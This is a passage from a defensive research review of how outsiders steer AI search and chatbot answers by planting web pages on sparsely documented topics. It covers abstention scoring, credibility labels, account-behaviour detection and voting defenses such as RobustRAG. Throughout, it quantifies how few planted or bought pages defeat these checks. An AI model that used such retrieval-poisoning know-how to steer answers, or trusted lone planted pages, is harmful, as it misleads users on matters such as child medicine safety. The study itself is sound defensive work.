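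Scammers could exploit similar gaps by planting fake customer-support numbers. While mapping the network they studied, Tang and colleagues found accounts that mostly advertised fake after-sales hotlines. They excluded 335 of these as a separate operation and didn't test whether AI assistants repeated the numbers. The method looks well suited to sparse topics, because a scammer can target each combination of brand and city, and few honest pages are likely to list a repair number for a given combination.

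### Missing failures and uncounted pages

Most of these studies can detect only campaigns that left a trace. NewsGuard begins with false claims that have already spread. Podqi counted risky sites that appeared in answers, so its rates leave out every fake shop that never appeared in one. These methods would miss nearly all failed attempts to steer answers about well-documented subjects. They would be just as likely to miss failures on sparse topics, such as the 15 unsubmitted pages that no AI system found in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues.

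Tang and colleagues come closest to counting failures because they chose clients by how much those clients had published, whether or not an assistant named them. This let them find categories where promotion seemed to achieve almost nothing. But their second test included only clients with at least five placements in each of six or more months, which would exclude a company that tried the service once, saw no result and gave up.

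Few of these studies measure how well documented each question was. "Obscure", "niche" and "smaller" are judgments about a claim or a brand, not counts of the independent sources a chatbot could have found. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* is a partial exception. It tested four models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations and recorded whether fact-checkers had debunked them. Across 2,268 answers, the models rejected the fabrication 81% of the time, repeated it in 3% of answers and left the matter unclear in 16%.

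The researchers found that a single published fact-check could be enough to move a model from hedging to rejection. If so, an outsider has a much harder task once even one honest source exists. This fits a working paper cited by NPR, in which Morgan Wack, a political scientist at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. However, fact-checkers tend to choose claims that have already attracted attention, so the debunked fabrications may also have had more ordinary news coverage, which may explain some of the rejections.

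## Tests of abstention and warnings

If AI systems are easiest to mislead where reliable sources are scarce, one defense is for them to recognize the scarcity and either abstain or answer with a warning. Abstaining means declining to answer or saying that the evidence is too thin. Before the promoter of Ulvexa published anything, the right reply to the parent would have been "I can't find any information about this."

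### A rule for when to answer

The simplest rule is to answer only if the chance of being right exceeds some threshold, t. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose building this rule into the tests that developers use. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

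p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, so a model that is 80% likely to be right would lose a point on average by answering. With t at 0.5, a mistake costs one point, and the same model would gain 0.6.

Most tests don't penalize mistakes, so even a wild guess has a better expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score below a passable answer with invented details. Developers compete on these scores, which encourages them to build models that guess confidently rather than abstain.

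The rule also works only if a model's confidence matches its accuracy. GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before the later stages of training. Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, argues in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that those stages destroy the match by penalizing "I don't know" as heavily as an error. Telling a model to abstain may not be enough either. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

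### Facts that appear once

A model can't work out some facts, such as birthdays, from a pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has just finished pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The argument uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. The share of items seen exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be one never seen before. So if many people's birthdays appear only once in the training data, many more people's birthdays probably don't appear at all. A model that has learned what sentences about birthdays look like will supply a plausible date for those people too. The formal result subtracts some small corrections. With a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, these come to about one percentage point, plus an allowance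 for any mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data.

Such errors are avoidable in principle. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never make anything up. Many facts about sparse topics appear only once or never in the training data, so a model that always answers will invent the most on these topics, and abstention should help most there.

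The proof assumes that every training document is accurate. If the only document about a person is a planted one, a model that has memorized it may be confident and wrong, and the threshold won't stop it from answering.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, without search tools. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs it and reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The rate would be close to 100% for a model that always guessed and zero for one that always knew when to abstain.

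| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The GPT figures are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the Claude figure from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the Gemini figures from the firm's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The large gap between companies suggests that guessing depends a good deal on how developers train their models.

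Models that guess less may also give fewer right answers. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Opus got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, while Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Per hundred questions, Opus gave roughly seven more right answers and 13 more wrong ones. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, Opus would do better than Carbon if the confidence threshold t were below about 0.35, and Carbon would do better if t were higher. Someone who asks whether a supplement is safe for a child presumably wants a threshold far above that.

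Rankings have begun to account for guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in its overall index of model ability and avoiding wrong guesses a weight of 5%.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) covers a wider range of questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, including ones with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Across 20 models, larger ones were hardly any better at abstaining, and training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at it on average. Those models are now old, so the result is more useful as a warning about reasoning training than as a measure of current systems.

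### When a planted page fills the gap

Such tests mostly measure what a model does when it lacks evidence. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024), for instance, uses 2,900 multiple-choice questions to examine how models handle unanswerable questions and gaps in their knowledge. Steering differs because a planted page provides apparent evidence. Once the promoter's page is online, a system that searches for Ulvexa finds a document that directly answers the parent's question.

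In the Bayesian model of steering, an outsider may need only a few planted pages to get past a confidence threshold, t. One unopposed page gives a system with no prior view 80% confidence in the false claim, so it answers if t is 0.75 and abstains if t is 0.9. A second page that appears independent raises its confidence to 94%, enough to answer at 0.9 too. Even if t is 0.99, the outsider needs only four pages. At that threshold, the system would also refuse to answer an honest question when three good pages support the answer and none contradict it.

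In *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2024), the leading models of the time answered well when the retrieved documents contained enough information to answer the question. When the documents didn't, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The researchers used a check of whether the documents were sufficient to help decide when a model should answer, which raised the share of its answers that were right by 2% to 10%.

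However, a document can be sufficient in this sense and still be false. A page that says "Ulvexa is safe for children over three" contains everything needed to answer the parent. A sufficiency check would stop the system from guessing from an irrelevant page, but it would accept this one.

A single document can overcome a model's caution. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted most of the claims about invented people when given one report. Phi4 accepted far fewer, which suggests that developers can influence how cautious a model is about a lone source.

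Guerra and colleagues provide a similar comparison on live AI search. ChatGPT had found little or nothing on their false claims before they published a page about each. For the 41 pages on the old domain or on sites submitted to Google, ChatGPT presented the planted material without a warning in 30 of 123 answers (24%), compared with 27% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro and 37% for Gemini. This isn't an exact before-and-after test, because the earlier check used different prompts, but a single page was evidently enough to get a false claim repeated without a warning fairly often.

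Warnings appeared in only about a quarter of the answers that cited or used a planted page. They were of the right kind, such as a note that a claim was unverified or that mainstream outlets had not confirmed it. Users could weaken the systems' caution by accident. When the researchers asked for newer discussions of an "emerging topic", the planted pages' success rate rose from 32% to 38% on Gemini and from 32% to 36% on Sonar Pro, but didn't change on ChatGPT. Each increase amounts to only a few answers, so it may be chance.

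Abstention protects better against outsiders who want to spread a claim than against those who want to hide one. Suppose the only page about a company's owner correctly reports a past bankruptcy. A system that answers only at 75% confidence or higher, and has 80% confidence in this report, will tell a lender about the bankruptcy. If the owner publishes one page denying it, the two pages cancel out, confidence falls to 50%, and the system abstains. The lender no longer learns about the bankruptcy, even though the system never repeats the false denial.

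### Google's warnings about data voids

Google has tried warning searchers when good results are scarce, with banners stating that there aren't many good matches, that results are changing quickly, or that some results "may not have reliable information on this topic". In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) studied how often these banners appeared by running 1.4 million search queries that people had shared on social media. They ran the full set in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024.

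About 1% of the searches produced a banner, nearly always the one about poor matches. The reliability banner appeared for 0.021% of queries in October (301 queries), 0.015% in March, and none in September. The average quality of the websites in the results had barely changed, so the researchers suspect that Google dropped the banner around August 2024, a few months before the US presidential election.

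Even when Google was using the reliability banner, it missed most of the poor results. The researchers gave each results page an average quality score from 0 to 1, based on ratings of the websites it listed. In October, 0.83% of pages scored 0.5 or lower, and only about one in 220 of those had the banner. Most pages with the banner scored above 0.5, so Google was evidently judging something other than average website quality. The researchers therefore also trained a model to recognize the kind of results that got the banner. The model confidently identified 1.16% of all October results pages as that kind, and Google had put the banner on 2% of these.

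The banner also appeared inconsistently. In June 2024, the researchers repeated the 301 October queries 73 times, about four and a half hours apart. Forty queries produced the banner every time, 166 never did, and another 90 produced it only some of the time. One of those 90, "mrna prions", led to anti-vaccine material and had a banner in 56 of the 73 checks. Changes in the search results explained some but not all of this variation.

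People could avoid the banner by adding a search operator, a command that restricts the results. The banner never appeared for any of the roughly 21,000 queries with an operator. At the average rate, only about four of them would have shown it, so its absence alone is weak evidence. But some of these queries returned only the lowest-rated websites. For example, "covid vaccine detox site:naturalnews.com" limits the results to a site with a quality score of zero. Anyone can share such a search as a link, and people who click on it may not notice the restriction.

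A new planted page might avoid both main types of warning. The promoter's page about Ulvexa would match the search exactly, so the poor-match banner would probably disappear once Google had indexed it. Ratings of known websites wouldn't help much, because a new site has no rating. In October, only about 890,000 of the 1.4 million results pages included at least one rated website outside social media.

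### Whether readers heed warnings

Robertson and colleagues cite research by Martel and Rand (2023) suggesting that warning labels on social media posts can reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread. They also cite Ludolph and colleagues (2016) and Epstein and colleagues (2017) as evidence that warnings generally help people evaluate biased or poor search results.

Warnings can also do harm on sparsely documented topics. According to Robertson and colleagues, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2024) found that warnings about sources with unknown reputations may slightly reduce trust in accurate sources. Many honest pages about obscure subjects come from sources with unknown reputations, including hobbyists, small companies and local newspapers.

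These results may not carry over fully to AI answers. A banner applies to the whole list of results below it, whereas a chatbot's warning may be half a sentence in a confident paragraph. But a chatbot can be more specific than a banner. From a warning such as "The only source I found is the manufacturer's website", the parent learns what is wrong with the evidence and what to look for next.

### What refusals cost

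Refusing to answer whenever few sources exist would prevent a lot of steering, but it would also withhold many good answers. Suppose an AI system gets 10,000 questions a month that each have only one relevant page, and outsiders planted that page for 1% of the questions. Refusing all of them would prevent 100 steered answers and withhold 9,900 unsteered ones, or 99 for each steered answer prevented.

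If the honest pages are all accurate, refusing to answer is worthwhile only when a steered answer does more than 99 times as much harm as an honest answer does good. The scoring rule has the same trade-off, with a penalty of 99 points corresponding to a threshold of 0.99. Very few people would weigh the harm that heavily for a question about an old radio or a village football club.

A more selective system would do better. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) evaluates abstention partly by the share of a model's refusals that were justified and the share of its potential errors that they prevented. Suppose the system recognizes 60 of the 100 planted pages but also mistakes a tenth of the 9,900 honest pages for planted ones. It then refuses 990 honest questions to prevent 60 steered answers, or 16.5 for each. It prevents 60% of the errors, but only about 6% of its refusals are justified because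 honest pages far outnumber planted ones.

Whether refusing is worthwhile also depends on the subject. If outsiders had planted 20% of the lone pages about children's supplements, refusing every such question would withhold only four honest answers for each steered one, and the harm prevented might be serious. A system could therefore set a high threshold for answering questions about medicines and a low one for old radios. It could also answer with a warning instead of refusing, so people would still get the honest information. But if 1% of the pages were planted, 99 out of 100 warnings would appear on honest answers, and readers might soon learn to ignore them.

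The chatbots in NewsGuard's audits declined far fewer news questions in 2025 than in 2024, so AI companies seem to have moved toward answering more. People evidently want answers about recent events, and a company may lose users if its chatbot declines more often than a competitor's.

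## Tests of provenance and source reputation

An AI system wouldn't need to attach a warning to every lone page if it could tell who published it and how far to trust them. This information, called provenance, can come from a digital signature, the site's reputation or the history of the account that posted the page.

### What provenance can establish

A digital signature ties content to whoever holds a secret key. The best-known standard, C2PA (named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), attaches a signed record to a file, usually a photo or video. The record lists who signed the file and how they made or edited it, and the signature no longer matches if anyone alters the file afterwards. Signatures could stop a fake shop from passing as a real one if the real shop signs its pages and the AI system has its public key. They don't stop a company from lying under its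 own name, so the promoter of Ulvexa could sign every page. A missing signature is also weak evidence of dishonesty while most honest pages are unsigned.

A site's reputation reflects its past pages and who links to them. It is a reasonable guide to the site's average page but a poor one for a new page, especially if anybody can post there. An account's history is more specific evidence. If one user praised a liver pill, a bicycle and a lender in the same week, for example, that suggests paid promotion. But a paid article can be accurate, and an account with a long, respectable history can still post something false.

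### How reputation affects an answer

Reputation affects which pages an AI system finds. Google generally assumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain. This may help explain why, in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, Gemini used planted pages on an old domain much more often than those on new sites. An honest expert who starts a website about an obscure subject lacks this advantage.

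AI companies can also keep lists of sites to trust or block, but such lists omit many sites, as did the ratings in the study of Google's warning banners.

Models can assess the sources they read. In tests by Schuster and colleagues, models favored claims from government sources over claims from social media users, but switched to the social media claim when it appeared twice.

Giving more weight to reputable sites can help a planted claim on a sparse topic. Suppose a system assumes that pages on large platforms are right 90% of the time and pages on unknown small sites 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a planted page on a large platform multiplies the odds of its claim by nine, while an accurate page on a hobbyist's site multiplies the odds against it by only 1.5. Six such hobbyist pages would be needed to outweigh the planted page, but two would be enough if the system weighted all pages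 equally. The same weights would protect the answer if the planted page were on the small site and the accurate page on the large one.

### Giving models credibility labels

In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models make better use of sources when each document is labeled high, medium or low in credibility. One test used 480 multiple-choice news questions. For each question, at least half of the articles were fakes that a language model had written to support a wrong option. The researchers labeled the fakes low in credibility and articles from reputable news sites high. They also trained some models to take such labels into account. The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

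| Model | No labels | Labels | Labels and special training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 18% | 21% | 44% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 20% | 23% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 32% | 61% |
| ChatGPT | 23% | 41% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 43% | 28% | not tested |

Labels alone helped some models a lot and others hardly at all, and the largest LLaMA model did much worse with them. Without credibility training, all five models in the table did better with reranked articles than with labeled ones. Credibility training gave the best results, but a control model with ordinary training reached 38% with the labels, so credibility training may account for only part of the gain.

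The labels in this test were also correct by design, because the researchers knew which articles were fake. A real system would have to estimate credibility, and a model that had learned to rely on labels would presumably rely on wrong ones too. Pan and colleagues propose a formula that gives each document a level from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T/threshold⌋, 1), S)

R is the document's relevance to the question, T is its age, and S is the reliability of its source. A document loses one level for each full threshold period of age, and its final level can't exceed its source's.

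If the threshold were a year, a highly relevant four-year-old page about an antique radio would drop to the lowest level, no matter how reliable its author, while a page planted last week on a trusted platform would get the highest. This would make outdated search terms even easier to exploit. Pan and colleagues took age into account for questions whose answers change over time, where it makes more sense.

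Ready-made credibility labels are lacking, so *CrEst* (2025) estimates the credibility of documents by weak supervision, which means learning from rough, automatic signals instead of labels that people assign by hand. An obvious signal is agreement between documents, but it helps only if the honest documents aren't outnumbered, and on a sparse topic the pages that agree may be the promoter's.

### Large sites that anyone can post on

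AI search depends heavily on a small number of sites. Liu and colleagues collected 17,211 citations from ten AI search systems. Each system's 20 most cited sites received between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Baidu's Wenxin) of its citations. For the median system, this share was lowest for news, at 30.7%, and highest for product questions, at 46.8%.

Many of these sites are large but not selective. Reddit was the most cited site on Google's AI search and Grok, YouTube on Perplexity, and Baidu's self-publishing platform, Baijiahao, on Wenxin. On average, ordinary users could publish on 12.7 of a system's top 20 sites. A preference for well-known sites can therefore favor a planted post on an open platform over an expert's own website. This is a serious weakness on rare subjects if the only honest source is a specialist with a small site. Liu and colleagues suggest limiting how much any one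 site can contribute to an answer, but warn that this may harm answers to narrow questions that legitimately depend on a specialized source.

Some evidence suggests that search also favors professional publishers, though the effect looks modest. PPC Land describes marketing adviser Kevin Indig's analysis of 60,000 Google searches. In 4,026 comparisons where a publisher's listicle and a company's own listicle appeared in the same results, the publisher's ranked higher 54% of the time. These rankings don't show which list was more accurate, and publishers may have ranked higher because they had more links or better writing. The companies were mostly not experts on obscure subjects, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a hobbyist would fare against a newspaper.

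Citing one kind of source less can also increase reliance on another that anyone can contribute to. According to PPC Land, ChatGPT cited 30% fewer listicles between December 2025 and January 2026, and Wikipedia and Reddit gained the lost share. Volunteers remove bad contributions from both sites, but they may be less likely to notice a false claim about something few people know.

### Why page text isn't enough

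Detecting AI-written text is one way to look for mass-produced planted pages. Madler (2026) reports in *SlopShape* that detectors based on word choice are nearly perfect on unedited text but often fail after rewording. In one earlier experiment he cites, paraphrasing cut a detector's success rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. Anthropic introduced a watermark in August 2026 but says it doesn't survive a complete rewording.

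The structure of a page is harder to disguise. Madler, of the company Sitefire, compared 2,250 company blog posts from before ChatGPT with 11,250 versions that five AI models wrote from summaries of the same posts. His classifier used 176 features, such as the order in which a post presents its evidence, and scored 97.0 out of 100 on a measure that weights human and AI posts equally. It scored 96.1 after the models reworded their posts.

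However, a classifier like this detects who or what wrote a page, not why they published it. A small repair shop may use AI to write an accurate page about a rare radio, so a system that rejected all AI-written pages might lose some of the few honest sources on a sparse topic. It could also accept false pages that a promoter paid a person to write.

Signs of promotion are also unreliable. Tang and colleagues studied listicles that AI assistants cited. The last paragraph repeated a brand name in 42% of the 106 pages connected to the paid network and 16% of 525 pages with no known connection. A filter that rejected every such page would remove about 45 network pages and 84 others. Checking whether an answer matches its citations wouldn't help, since an answer can accurately summarize a planted page.

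### Judging accounts by their behavior

Tang and colleagues therefore recommend looking at how accounts behave together. In the network they mapped, one title template for anti-wrinkle products appeared 751 times across 215 accounts. When a Bilibili account posted about a client, another account typically did so about 24 hours later, compared with 90 hours if the timing had been random. The researchers also found 363 pairs of accounts that repeatedly used the same titles on different platforms, with the second article typically appearing 32 minutes after the first.

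Their rule for identifying network accounts had a precision of 92.3% (the share of accepted accounts that a human reviewer judged to be in the network) and a recall of 92.3% (the share of network accounts it found). These figures are less impressive than they sound because 65 of the 72 accounts in the sample belonged to the network, so a rule that accepted every account would have had a precision of 90.3% and a recall of 100%.

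A platform would have far more ordinary accounts. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 accounts belonged to a network, and the rule flagged 92 of them along with 5% of the rest. It would wrongly flag 495 accounts, so only about 16% of the flagged accounts would belong to the network. The platform might reasonably use such a rule to choose accounts for human review, but not to delete them automatically.

Liu and colleagues suggest an abrupt change of subject as another possible warning sign, after noticing that the accounts behind their $14 purchase had promoted unrelated businesses. They didn't test how well it works, and it would probably have missed much of the network that Tang and colleagues studied, because none of the main Bilibili accounts had posted ordinary content for a year before turning to promotion. An account's age isn't a reliable sign of honesty either, because 250 accounts were registered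 long ago but first posted in 2024 or later.

Behavioral detection works best against campaigns that need many posts or serve many clients. It could catch a vendor who uses the same accounts to promote Ulvexa and a hundred other products. A promoter who publishes one page on a personal website leaves no burst of posts or copied titles to detect, and on a sparsely documented topic, one page can be enough to steer an AI answer.

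### Google's rules and their effects

Google's spam policies now cover "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land (2026) reports that Google published this clarification on May 15, 2026, and that it applied existing rules to AI answers instead of adding new ones. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites a Cornell Tech paper on how hard it is to enforce the policy at the source.

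Several of the existing rules concern borrowed reputation. Google prohibits buying an expired domain mainly to exploit its ranking, for example to sell medical products on a former medical charity's site. It also prohibits placing outside content on an established site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking. Outside the European Economic Area (EEA), Google staff can penalize such pages. Within the EEA, Google may instead treat them as separate from the main site, so that over time they rank on their own merits. The EEA approach directly addresses the presumption that a new page is as good as the rest of its site.

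However, this policy exempts forums and other sites designed for users' posts, which are the easiest places to plant a page. Google has separate rules against spam on these sites, and in October 2026 it extended its guidance to tools that let users publish shared pages, generated content or web apps (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*). Site owners still have to find the spam, and they may not recognize it in a well-written post about an unknown supplement.

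Google has also made open platforms less prominent. After its May 2026 core update, a broad change to its rankings, the search visibility of forums, question-and-answer sites and open-publishing sites fell by 24% in the United Kingdom and 12% in the United States, according to Solis's *Google May 2026 Core Update Analysis*. This reduction affects honest hobbyists as well as promoters.

Penalties in ordinary search can carry over to AI answers. According to GSQi, a search consultant's blog, sites hit by Google's August 2026 spam update could also disappear from AI Overviews and AI Mode, and from ChatGPT when it used Google's results.

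The best-documented change concerns companies that publish listicles ranking their own product first. Between April and June 2026, the search consultant Lily Ray examined Google's AI answers to 100 questions about the best business software (*Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win in AI Search*). In 224 of the 323 cases (69%) where an answer cited such a list, the answer didn't recommend the company that published it. For example, Google cited two lists by the survey company Pollfish but recommended competitors named in them, including SurveyMonkey and Typeform.

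Ray believes that Google changed how it treats these lists, but she has no earlier figures, so little-known companies may always have been left out about as often as they are now. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a later analysis in which citations of such lists had fallen by 38% and answers that used them left out the company that published the list 83% of the time.

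Other evidence is less clear. Indig found that 62% of companies' own listicles had gained search traffic since January, but he sampled pages that still ranked in August, so he probably missed those Google had removed. PPC Land reports that data from the firm Peec showed no drop in citations of self-promoting listicles on ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's AI products or Copilot. Google may have acted after Peec collected its data, or the two analyses may have addressed different questions.

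Even if Google made the change Ray suspects, it would mostly protect topics that many sources cover. The companies that Google recommended tended to have many more links and mentions elsewhere on the web, so their reputation didn't depend on their own lists. Google can choose from several such companies when someone asks about survey software, but it has only the promoter's account when someone asks about Ulvexa.

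## Tests of source counts and diversity thresholds

An AI system that can't determine which pages are reliable can still count how many support the same claim. The simplest way to use that count is a diversity threshold, which lets the system state a claim only if a minimum number of independent sources support it. More elaborate methods treat each retrieved page as a vote.

### One passage, one vote

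The best-known voting defense is RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. Suppose someone asks for the name of the highest mountain and the system retrieves ten passages. The model answers the question ten times, using only one passage each time, and outputs "I don't know" if that passage doesn't help. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only one of the ten answers.

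For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. One planted passage adds one vote, so it can't change the result if the right answer leads by at least two votes among the other passages. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without access to the passages.

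Because each passage has so little influence, the researchers can work out every final answer an attacker could cause by planting a given number of passages. If all of those answers are right, they certify the question, meaning the attack will fail whatever the planted passages contain. The table shows results for the keyword method with ten passages, one of which is planted in the certified test.

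| Model and question set | Accuracy without RobustRAG | Accuracy with RobustRAG | Certified questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 69% | 71% | 38% |
| Llama-2-7B, RealtimeQA | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5, RealtimeQA | 65% | 56% | 38% |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 59% | 54% | 37% |

The two accuracy columns show results without an attack. RobustRAG barely lowered the open models' accuracy on short answers, but it lowered GPT-3.5's by up to nine points. It did worse on long answers, where keywords lose detail, and GPT-3.5's average score for writing biographies fell from 77 to 59 out of 100.

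An attack on an uncertified question can still fail. When Xiang and colleagues tried two common attacks on the open models, the attacker's answer appeared at most 15% of the time with the defense, compared with 37% to 100% without it. But the share of questions that can be certified falls as more passages are planted, and reaches zero when five of the ten are planted.

### When the honest passages run out

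Xiang and colleagues write that the problem is solvable only if useful honest passages outnumber planted ones. This is the same breakdown point of one half, except that irrelevant passages don't count toward the honest total.

Useful passages can be scarce even for ordinary questions. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) measured what share of the passages retrieved through Google contained the right answer word for word. The average was 31% for Natural Questions, 26% for RealtimeQA and 19% for TriviaQA. That is about two or three passages in ten, so two or three planted passages could match them in number.

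RobustRAG requires less agreement when few passages yield an answer. For short answers, it keeps a keyword that appears in at least min(0.2 × n, 3) answers, where n is the number of passages that yielded an answer other than "I don't know". If ten passages yield answers, a keyword has to appear in two of them. If five or fewer do, one is enough. Xiang and colleagues lower the threshold so that the system doesn't discard every keyword, but this also allows keywords from a single planted page to meet it. If nine passages don't mention Ulvexa and the promoter's page describes it as safe, RobustRAG keeps all the promoter's keywords.

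ReliabilityRAG replaces the vote with a search for the largest group of passages that don't contradict one another. A model answers from each passage separately, and another model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. If two groups are the same size, the system chooses the one with higher-ranked passages, on the assumption that it is harder for outsiders to plant a page near the top. The model then answers from the full text of the chosen passages, which preserves more detail than keywords. Without an attack, GPT-4o-mini got 76% of RealtimeQA questions right with this defense, 71% with RobustRAG and 77% with neither.

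If the contradiction checks were perfect, ReliabilityRAG would select exactly the genuine passages whenever fewer than half were planted. With imperfect checks, the proof requires that at most a fifth be planted, and the guarantee is strong only when there are many passages. In simulations with ten passages, the method withstood about three planted ones.

The system has no protection against the page about Ulvexa, because it removes passages that produce "I don't know" before it looks for contradictions. The promoter's page is then the largest consistent group by itself. Trusting rankings may increase the risk. In a version that samples from 50 passages, a planted passage ended up in the chosen group for 0.8% of questions when it ranked last and 61% when it ranked first. A page about a name that nobody else uses will probably rank first.

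Shen and colleagues also tested several planted passages at once. Too few of the original passages contained the answer, so the researchers replaced the others with reworded copies of those that did. With four planted passages out of ten, ReliabilityRAG then answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, twice as many as RobustRAG. This is a fair test of the algorithm, but much of the honest majority consisted of these copies. Neither group breaks down its results by the number of honest passages that answered each question, which would show how quickly the protection weakens as a topic becomes sparser.

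Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) state their assumptions most openly in *Through the Stealth Lens*. Their defense removes passages that receive an unusual share of the model's attention while it writes, because a few planted passages can override many honest ones only if they have outsized influence. They assume that planted passages are a minority and that at least two honest ones support the right answer, so if the filter removes one honest passage, another remains. If only one honest page answers the question, it may get most of the attention, and the filter could delete it.

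Tests of newer defenses have mostly used equally small attacks. *RAGSentinel* (2026) reports low attack success with one planted passage among 8 to 18, and the standard test in *PRA-RAG* (2026) uses one among 8. *GuardRAG* (2026) looks for suspicious clusters of similar passages, but acknowledges that the signal may be too weak when the system retrieves only a few planted passages, and that honest passages that closely agree can look like a coordinated attack.

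A majority of genuine sources may not be enough to protect an answer. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) expected their defense to work until half the passages were planted. The measured limits were 21%, 25% and 56% of passages in three collections. One planted page among four already makes up 25%.

Their system also asked three models from different companies to vote, but all three read the same passages. Agreement among the models reached 0.96 out of 1 while the attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that RobustRAG's independence comes from reading passages separately, and that using different models is no substitute. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a similar failure. Its agents shared a feed of evidence and accepted a rumor more than half the time, whether they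 took a majority vote or had another model review the material.

### Voting during training

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi developed a similar defense for training data. It divides the training set into many separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote among their answers. A planted document belongs to only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 60 of 100 models give the right answer and 40 give the same wrong one, an attacker needs at least ten documents to force a tie, since each changed vote reduces the lead by two.

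Splitting the training data among 100 models and having them vote works when many parts contain evidence about the question. If only one honest document mentions a fact, only one model is trained on it, and the other 99 have to guess or abstain. Three planted documents in different parts would then produce three informed votes against one. Splitting the data also makes rare facts harder to learn, and training a hundred language models would be very expensive.

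The guarantee doesn't fully apply to AI search either. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) points out that it covers a single decision made by vote, whereas AI search normally retrieves several documents. A planted document can lose the vote for first place and still be among those the model reads.

### A threshold of three sources

Suppose an AI system gets 100 questions, of which 40 have one honest source, 25 have two and 35 have three or more. If it requires three sources for every claim, it has to refuse 65 of the questions, even if nobody has planted any sources.

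In return, steering becomes slightly more expensive. If the system adopts the majority claim but also requires at least T sources, the majority-count formula becomes

planted pages = max(T, min(h, ⌊k/2⌋) + 1)

where h is again the number of honest pages and k the number the system reads. The table assumes that the system reads at least five pages.

| Minimum number of sources | Honest questions refused | Planted pages needed with no honest source | With one honest source | With two |
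|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 40 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 65 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Requiring three sources for a claim means an outsider must plant two extra pages when no sources exist, one extra page when there is one honest source, and no extra pages when there are two or more. The threshold can also keep the system from stating an accurate claim while allowing a false one, as when there is one accurate page and three planted ones.

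The threshold would still stop casual attempts. Even a two-source minimum should have kept out the single planted pages that Guerra and colleagues tested. But an outsider who knows the rule can publish more pages. Liu and colleagues bought 13 posts on five platforms for $14, enough to pass a threshold of three whether the system counts posts or platforms. The system would count them as one source only if it knew that one customer had paid for them all.

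The threshold's strength therefore depends on the price of a source that looks independent. At the $1.08 per post that Liu and colleagues paid, raising the requirement from one source to three costs the outsider about $2. If each source had to be an established site that charges $1,000, the same increase would cost $2,000. The threshold would block the same honest questions in both cases.

### Measuring independence

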